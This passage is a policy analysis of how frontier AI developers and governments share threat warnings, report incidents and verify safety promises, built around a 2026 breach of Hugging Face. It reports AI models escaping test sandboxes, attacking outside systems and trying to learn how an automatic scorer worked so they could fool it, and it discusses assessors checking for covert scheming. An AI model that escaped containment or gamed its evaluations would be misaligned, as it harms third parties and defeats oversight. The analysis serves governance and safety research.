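The Forum's experts and lawyers spent about a year on the scope and the legal protections. Competition law was one obstacle, because rivals who discuss unreleased products can end up coordinating prices or launch dates. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause this problem, and the same reasoning probably applies to most jailbreaks. Sharing news of a dangerous capability is more delicate, since a rival can also learn from it how good the next model is and when to expect it.

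Trade secrets were the other obstacle, so the agreement allows members to use what they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as building safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. A member could train its model to resist an attack that another member had found, but could not use the same information to make a better product. The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement itself, so outsiders cannot tell who checks compliance or what happens to a member that breaks the rule.

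In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful biological or cyber work. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and to build channels to governments where needed.

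This is weak evidence that the channel works. The Forum gave no number of warnings, no time from discovery to sharing and no example of a fix that resulted. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), had already found that details of how the agreement was used were unclear, and the progress report did little to clarify them. Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the typical delay and the share that led to a fix without revealing the flaws.

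### Sharing information about Chinese copying

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort and pointed to a memo in which it had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*.

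This has a safety rationale, because a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and its developer may publish it for anyone to use. Someone who uses false accounts to send a model millions of questions could also count as a threat under the agreement, because it covers unauthorized access.

Members' commercial interest in stopping copying is at least as clear. US officials estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Roya News, and the cheaper Chinese models are taking their customers. Members would have this commercial reason to stop a copy even if it were safe.

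On the public evidence, this sharing looks mainly like protection of the members' business, with some benefit for safety. It would look more like safety work if members also warned developers outside the Forum when someone was copying those developers' models, or if they focused on copies with dangerous abilities rather than copies that merely sold well. The Forum's limits on use also support this reading, since they allow members to profile attackers "solely for safety and security purposes".

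The commercial motive gives companies a reason to maintain the channel, and they can later use the same contacts to warn each other about biological weapons. But this motive also makes the Forum look like an alliance against Chinese companies, which will make it harder to bring in a Chinese developer, even to exchange warnings that both sides need.

### When rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* summarises the tests and findings.

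Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine safety tests. It found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but was concerned that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against their users. Claude did well on conflicting instructions. In the tests for invented facts, it often refused to answer when it might have been wrong, which avoids errors but makes a model less useful.

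Companies know where to look for faults in a rival's model and have a reason to find them. But these tests came too late to serve as a warning, because the public was already using all the models tested. The tests did not include GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model when the results appeared.

The exercise also depended on goodwill that could easily have run out. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service. The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. A club could make such tests routine by having its members agree to them in advance. An independent tester could handle unreleased models so that no rival sees them.

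### What companies give governments

The US institute has agreements with five developers to test their models before release. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report. The companies take part voluntarily. They get testing by experts who may know about threats the government keeps secret, and the government sees a model before the public does.

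President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order that lets the government designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process and ask their developers for up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, which houses the US institute, only advises. The order does not mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new access would connect with the institute's tests. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws.

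In August the administration met leading developers to discuss the framework. It decided not to publish the details, the list of participating companies or the criteria for choosing models, according to Fortune (2026). Without that list, allied governments cannot tell whether anyone in Washington has examined a model that their hospitals and banks are about to use.

A window before release also misses models that a company never plans to release. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. An unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every quarter, as the model-testing nonprofit METR notes.

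The EU also depended on developers' goodwill until August 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it received access, if needed, once its legal powers began. Since 2 August, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web.

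### What one government may pass to another

An institute that tests a model under a voluntary agreement usually has to keep the developer's secrets, so it can share its findings with a foreign institute only if the developer consents. This can work well, as it did in late 2024, when both developers agreed to let the US and UK institutes jointly test OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Network's joint exercises do not show that institutes can pass on a confidential warning, because anyone could download the models the Network named.

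The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and EU members exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU once they have a confidentiality agreement, without needing consent in each case. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, urge the United States to use this route because the EU's AI Office may soon know things about American models that American officials do not. They also find it odd that some US state laws stop officials from passing on what they learn about internal use. California's emergency services office must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

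Rivals will not sign an agreement that covers everything. The US and China could still use their incident channel to send a short message stating that a model has escaped, which systems it is attacking, and that no government ordered the attack. This would help the other side protect itself without revealing how the model works. The two governments still have to agree on what triggers a message, as do the signatories of the Paris Declaration, who promised to develop early warning systems.

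### What a legal duty adds

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Members tell one another | A member decides to share | None published | No |
| US executive order | Developers give federal agencies access | The government designates a model and the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers tell the state emergency services office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
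| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models tell the AI Office | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| International Health Regulations | States tell the World Health Organization | A possible international health emergency | 24 hours after assessing it | Yes |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | States tell affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | A release that could harm people in another country | Immediately | Yes |

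A legal duty to disclose makes silence more expensive for companies that would rather hide bad news. Suppose that disclosing a breach costs a company 10 in lost business, while hiding it costs 30 if the truth comes out and nothing otherwise. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs 6 on average, so the company keeps quiet. Adding a fine of 50 for hidden breaches that are discovered raises that average to 16, so disclosure becomes cheaper. But if the chance of discovery is only 10%, silence costs 8 on average even with the fine, and the company still says nothing.

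A duty to report also makes disclosure less embarrassing. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. If every developer has to report, filing a report no longer makes a company look unusually careless. The Commission has tried to reduce the stigma further by making clear that a report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

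International reporting duties also depend on the chance of discovery. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the notification convention five months later, and it entered into force a month after that, far faster than the Council of Europe's AI convention. It helped that the duty was simple and the accident had frightened everyone. The World Health Organization can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, so a government that hides an outbreak may not keep it secret for long. However, when the organization asked China on 1 January 2020 about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China took two days to answer instead of the required one and faced no penalty.

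Legal reporting duties can also make reports less detailed. When a report may become evidence in court, lawyers tend to remove whatever the law does not require, and Arnold and Llerena note that US state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. A tight deadline can force a company to guess at causes it has not yet investigated. If the duty to report depends on the company's own risk assessment, the company has a reason to make that assessment less thorough.

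A good reporting rule would require developers to send a short notice of an incident at once and a full account later, and would let the authority ask questions in between. Near misses need a less punitive system. In American aviation, pilots report them to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar office for AI could collect reports of near misses from all developers, remove the names and tell everyone what went wrong.

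### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it never meant to release. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models and datasets. The incident tested nearly every kind of channel for sharing warnings, incidents and confidential findings at once. The dates come from OpenAI (2026), Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) and other press reports.

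| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face discovers an attack by unknown AI agents and stops it | Its own security work |
| By 16 July | Police and the public learn of the attack, but not who was behind it | Hugging Face's report and public notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Direct contact, as a customer |
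| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own models were responsible | An internal alert and an investigation |
| By 21 July | The European Commission learns of OpenAI's role | Private notice |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public learn of OpenAI's role | Direct contact and a blog post |
| By late July | The maker of the software that the models exploited learns of the flaw | Private notice |
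| By 25 September | Dozens of other organisations learn that OpenAI's models had affected them | Notices sent in stages |

Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report. The attack began by 9 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to discover that its own models were responsible. It then told Hugging Face and the public within about a day, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved almost no time. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

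Those early signs belonged in an information-sharing channel. The Forum's agreement covers models acting on their own, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI warned the other members, before or after the attack. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and Meta also disclosed a breakout, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. A warning in June might have led both companies to check their test environments sooner. After the attack, employees of rival developers asked OpenAI for details in public posts, which suggests that they had learned little through any private channel.

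Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so the agreement gave it no right to a warning. Its public notice did more to spread the news than any club or regulator did, though Hugging Face could not name the attacker. A commenter on its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) asked whether there was any feed for such warnings.

California's reporting duty did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency services official said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.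 Arnold and Llerena think it excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception, but they doubt that the incident showed enough risk of catastrophe. A state can learn more from reports of harmless breakouts than from reports of disasters, which it would hear about anyway. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

The EU did better, though it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone in July, but the companies knew it would soon be able to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report of the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents.

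A later incident, known as RubyGems, had already come up in September. OpenAI did not formally report it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Act does not clearly define how serious a reportable incident must be.

In October the Commission announced that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Experts dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, so the requests may end in court. They still show the authority's main advantage over a club, which is the legal power to keep asking after a company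 thinks it has disclosed enough. The unit responsible had 36 people when its powers began, so it cannot do this often.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were much fuller than any US state law would have required. On 26 August it published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published 91 pages after studying about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. In July OpenAI had said that the models were looking for the answers to their test. But the two nonprofits found that the models could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A law requiring a full explanation within five days would have put the wrong one on record. But OpenAI chose the period that the nonprofits studied, 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs.

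The people warned last were mostly bystanders. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review was still under way in late September, more than two months after the attack. OpenAI was starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security or disrupted a service. That order makes sense, and finding every affected website takes time, but a small company whose passwords were stolen needs a warning at least as urgently as a regulator does.

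A lack of preparation also hampered the response. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. It then used an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work only after the attack. A club could approve likely victims for such access in advance, which would require little of its members.

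*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a more general form of preparation. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and agencies would each file a plan with a public authority, saying what they would do if a particular event happened. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test them in exercises. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had filed such plans, each would have known whom to call at the other. Mengesha thinks that openness about plans may help a great deal even without a legal commitment, so a club could begin by collecting plans from its own members. The plans would be less useful for an event that nobody had imagined, and companies may prefer to keep their options open.

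### Signs that a channel is failing

Most signs that a confidential channel is failing also have an innocent explanation. The last column lists evidence that could show which explanation is right without revealing what members shared.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Members share only old, fixed or already published flaws | Nobody found anything serious that year | The share of warnings sent before the sender had fixed the flaw |
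| Victims and other outsiders hear last | The developer could not identify them sooner | Days from discovery to warning, counted separately for members, governments and victims |
| Nobody can name a change that followed a warning | Describing the change would help attackers | An independent person's count of fixes, delayed releases and new safeguards |
| Members learn of one another's incidents from the news | The developer did not know about the incident either | The date when its staff first saw signs of trouble |
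| One or two companies send nearly all the reports | They have more incidents, or look harder for them | The results of outside tests on the quieter companies' models |
| Reports contain only what the law requires | The investigation has just begun | A fuller report by a fixed date |
| Warnings about competitors outnumber warnings about dangerous abilities | Copying happens more often than dangerous discoveries | Whether non-members at risk received the same warnings |

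## Checking whether promises are kept

A company that reports an incident chooses what to include, and the report's recipients can rarely find out what was left out. Safety promises have the same weakness, so how much another government or company can rely on one depends on who examines the evidence and whether the party that made the promise can deny them access to it.

### Five methods of checking

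| Method | Who examines the evidence | What a cheat could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Only the party that made the promise | Almost anything, including tests it never ran |
| Published report in a common format | The same party, though outsiders can compare its answers with others' | Bad results that no question asks about, and false answers that outsiders cannot test |
| Peer review | Other members | Whatever the reviewers don't ask for, or overlook because their own review comes next |
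| Independent audit | An outsider whom the party has let in | Records outside the agreed scope, and evidence it has a right to redact |
| Inspection by right | An inspector whom the party cannot lawfully refuse | Sites, chips or models that it never declared |

A company's self-report is weak evidence that it kept a promise. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the US and UK institutes and three private testers had worked on its o3 model, and that they had received early versions as well as release candidates. A company could truthfully say the same after giving its testers only a few days, or after withholding records they needed.

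No major AI club yet reviews its members' compliance as the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee do. The closest equivalent came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models.

The order in the table is only a rough guide. An auditor who can read all of a company's records may learn more than an inspector with a legal right to visit three named buildings.

### The Seoul commitments

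At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models' risks below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.

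Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework, and only 12 of the 20 companies had done so by the end of 2025. The promise to stop at a threshold is much harder to check because each company sets its own threshold, measures its own models against it, and can rewrite the framework when the threshold becomes inconvenient.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify which capabilities would make them pause. The method measures what companies wrote, so a company could raise its score by improving its document without changing what it does.

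In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises, which companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same score as a company with no security.

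The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade seven companies in July 2025, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. The experts could use public documents and the companies' survey answers, but they could not inspect the companies' internal work either. All three studies are therefore good evidence that companies disclose too little, but much weaker evidence about how safely they work.

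When Google was accused of breaking its Seoul commitments in 2025, nobody had the job of checking or the authority to decide whether it had. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of a breach. Google disagreed and faced no penalty.

### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD runs a reporting system for the G7's code of conduct. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Several of the 20 do not train frontier models.

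Because the companies answer the same questions, it is easier to see when one has a procedure that another lacks. But the answers mostly describe policies. A reader learns that a company tests for dangerous capabilities, but usually not what it found, which version it tested, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release. The companies write the answers themselves, and nobody audits the answers before publication.

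The OECD revised the reporting framework in May 2026. Better questions can make the reports easier to compare, but to check whether an answer is true, a company would have to attach evidence to it or let an outsider confirm it. The G7 could ask for this without a treaty, perhaps starting with one or two answers about each company's most capable model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control in each company:

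- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

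This promise is stronger than those of Seoul or Hiroshima because it includes an outside auditor. However, the auditor reports to the board, and the terms Mascellino describes do not require it to share its findings with the government, the other signatories or the public. A company could choose a lenient auditor or withhold a critical report without its rivals knowing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the accord when they announced outside assessors that autumn. The accord probably had little influence on Anthropic's decision, because METR had been working there since August and the company had publicly promised the arrangement before the accord existed. A better test of the accord's influence is whether Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia admit outside assessors.

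### The assessors inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its last version before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound.

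Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

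The first major report came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

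The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss.

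A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Governments in a club should expect the same refusal unless members agree on access beforehand.

The assessment revealed something that a self-report had obscured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public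 statement was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean something quite different. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This disagreement is also some evidence against the harshest criticism of the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, but it was still willing to contradict Anthropic on an important point. Gyges is right, however, that METR lacks such authority. Anthropic likens its assessors to the examiners that regulators station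 in large banks, but those examiners work for a government agency, often in teams of dozens, and the bank cannot remove them.

### The narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a more limited programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of the promise. The details below come from the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

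| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
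| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks; a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use | Nothing about models that OpenAI has not released |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging limit on Transluce's work, because the models behind the Hugging Face attack included one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also decides whether to give Transluce more access, although Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

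Transluce won one term that other assessors should ask for. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to that committee. OpenAI's managers can therefore keep evidence from the public but not from the committee that oversees them.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal when a report could help attackers, but an agreement should set a maximum, or the company could postpone an embarrassing finding until after a launch.

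### Could a club build on these arrangements?

A club could build on them quite quickly, following the example of a trial that METR ran between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One assessor can therefore examine several rivals without passing their secrets between them.

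Redactions mattered little in the spring but a great deal in the autumn, probably because the autumn report was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which competitors want to know. Confidentiality will therefore cause the most trouble when a club tries to check whether a promise to slow down has been kept.

More basically, there may be nothing precise to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which developers make specific claims and assessors try to verify or disprove them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to undermine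 their developers' control during internal use. An assessor can search the records for a counterexample, but finding none would not prove the claim.

The Network or the Frontier Model Forum could adopt a list of such claims for all developers. It could then add four conditions that the present agreements mostly lack:

- A company cannot end an assessment early or choose a new assessor without telling the other members.
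- Two or three cleared officials from member governments read the unredacted report and publicly confirm whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
- Assessors get the same access at every company, so that a favourable report does not simply reflect a narrower search.
- Members pay into a common fund, and somebody other than the assessed company distributes the money.

The last condition matters because Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, which should help with the shortage of staff. But an evaluator in a partnership that large has a strong reason to please its partner. METR avoids direct payment by relying on donations, and it already works with the UK institute and the EU's AI Office,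 so it could link a club to the companies.

Even with these conditions, a company could leave the club and dismiss its assessors. A national law requiring outside assessments would still apply to a company that left, but not to governments that run their own secret projects.

### What treaty inspectors could check

A treaty could give inspectors a right of entry that does not depend on continued goodwill. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits above a certain amount of computing power, covering models, information security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

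Most such proposals focus on computing power because it depends on physical hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 29,000 chips 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A state would find it hard to hide such a run, because satellite images, electricity records or the few companies that make such chips could reveal it.

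| What the treaty limits | What inspectors could check | How a state could get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Makers' sales records, serial numbers and counts at declared sites | Smuggle chips, or rent them in a country outside the treaty |
| Large data centres | Power use, cooling, satellite images and site visits | Spread the work over several ordinary-looking sites |
| Large training runs | Chip logs and repeats of parts of a declared run | Disguise training as everyday use of a finished model |
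| Better algorithms | Very little without access to researchers and their code | Discover a more efficient method and keep quiet |
| Stolen or published weights | Whether the developer guards its weights well | Copy them, which removes nothing from the original site |

Timing matters as much as access. If inspectors visited every six months on known dates, a developer could complete a 100-day training run between two visits. If they came at random times, twice a year on average, they would have about a 42% chance of arriving during the run. With twelve visits a year on average, the chance would be about 96%. Inspectors would still have to recognise what they saw, and they could visit only sites they knew about. Permanent monitoring equipment would reduce the number of visits needed, but states would have to trust that it was not also being used to steal their secrets.

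### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for such an inspectorate. Its inspectors compare the nuclear material a state has declared with what they measure, and look for signs that some has gone to a weapons programme. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" also stress how different the two technologies are. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real.

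Some of the works that Hatz reviews are more hopeful. Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on hardware, but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors cannot look for missing material as they can by weighing uranium.

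The agency's record supports a cautious version of the comparison. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s while Iraq built a secret enrichment programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state must accept it separately. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspectors with a right of access can therefore warn other states about a breach, but they cannot stop a government that is willing to be caught, and they are less effective at undeclared sites.

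The politics of nuclear verification may be harder to copy than the methods. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, write that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed to lock in US dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from catching up. China would probably raise the same objection to a US-led AI inspectorate that kept it a few months behind.

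The comparison is weakest on efficiency. A bomb still needs roughly as much uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. A treaty that inspected only larger runs would have missed them. If a developer could cut the computing power needed to a tenth, the run in the earlier example would need 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply.

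Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high. Outsiders who watch only data centres and chip sales can therefore misjudge what a company is doing, even when it hides nothing unusual. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so inspecting it would slow a cheat. But a treaty would also need people inside the laboratories who could see how capable the models had become, which is the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

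### When weak checking is enough

Self-reports are good enough for shared test formats, where a member would gain nothing from a false report, and for promises that outsiders can test themselves. For example, if a company promises that its public model will refuse to help with biological weapons, any competent institute can try to get the model to help.

Safeguards on internal models need an independent audit, because nobody outside the company can otherwise see whether the safeguards exist. The auditor must be able to see the models during training and report a serious failure to someone outside the company, but does not have to come from a treaty body. Keeping the details secret is acceptable if another trusted party has read them.

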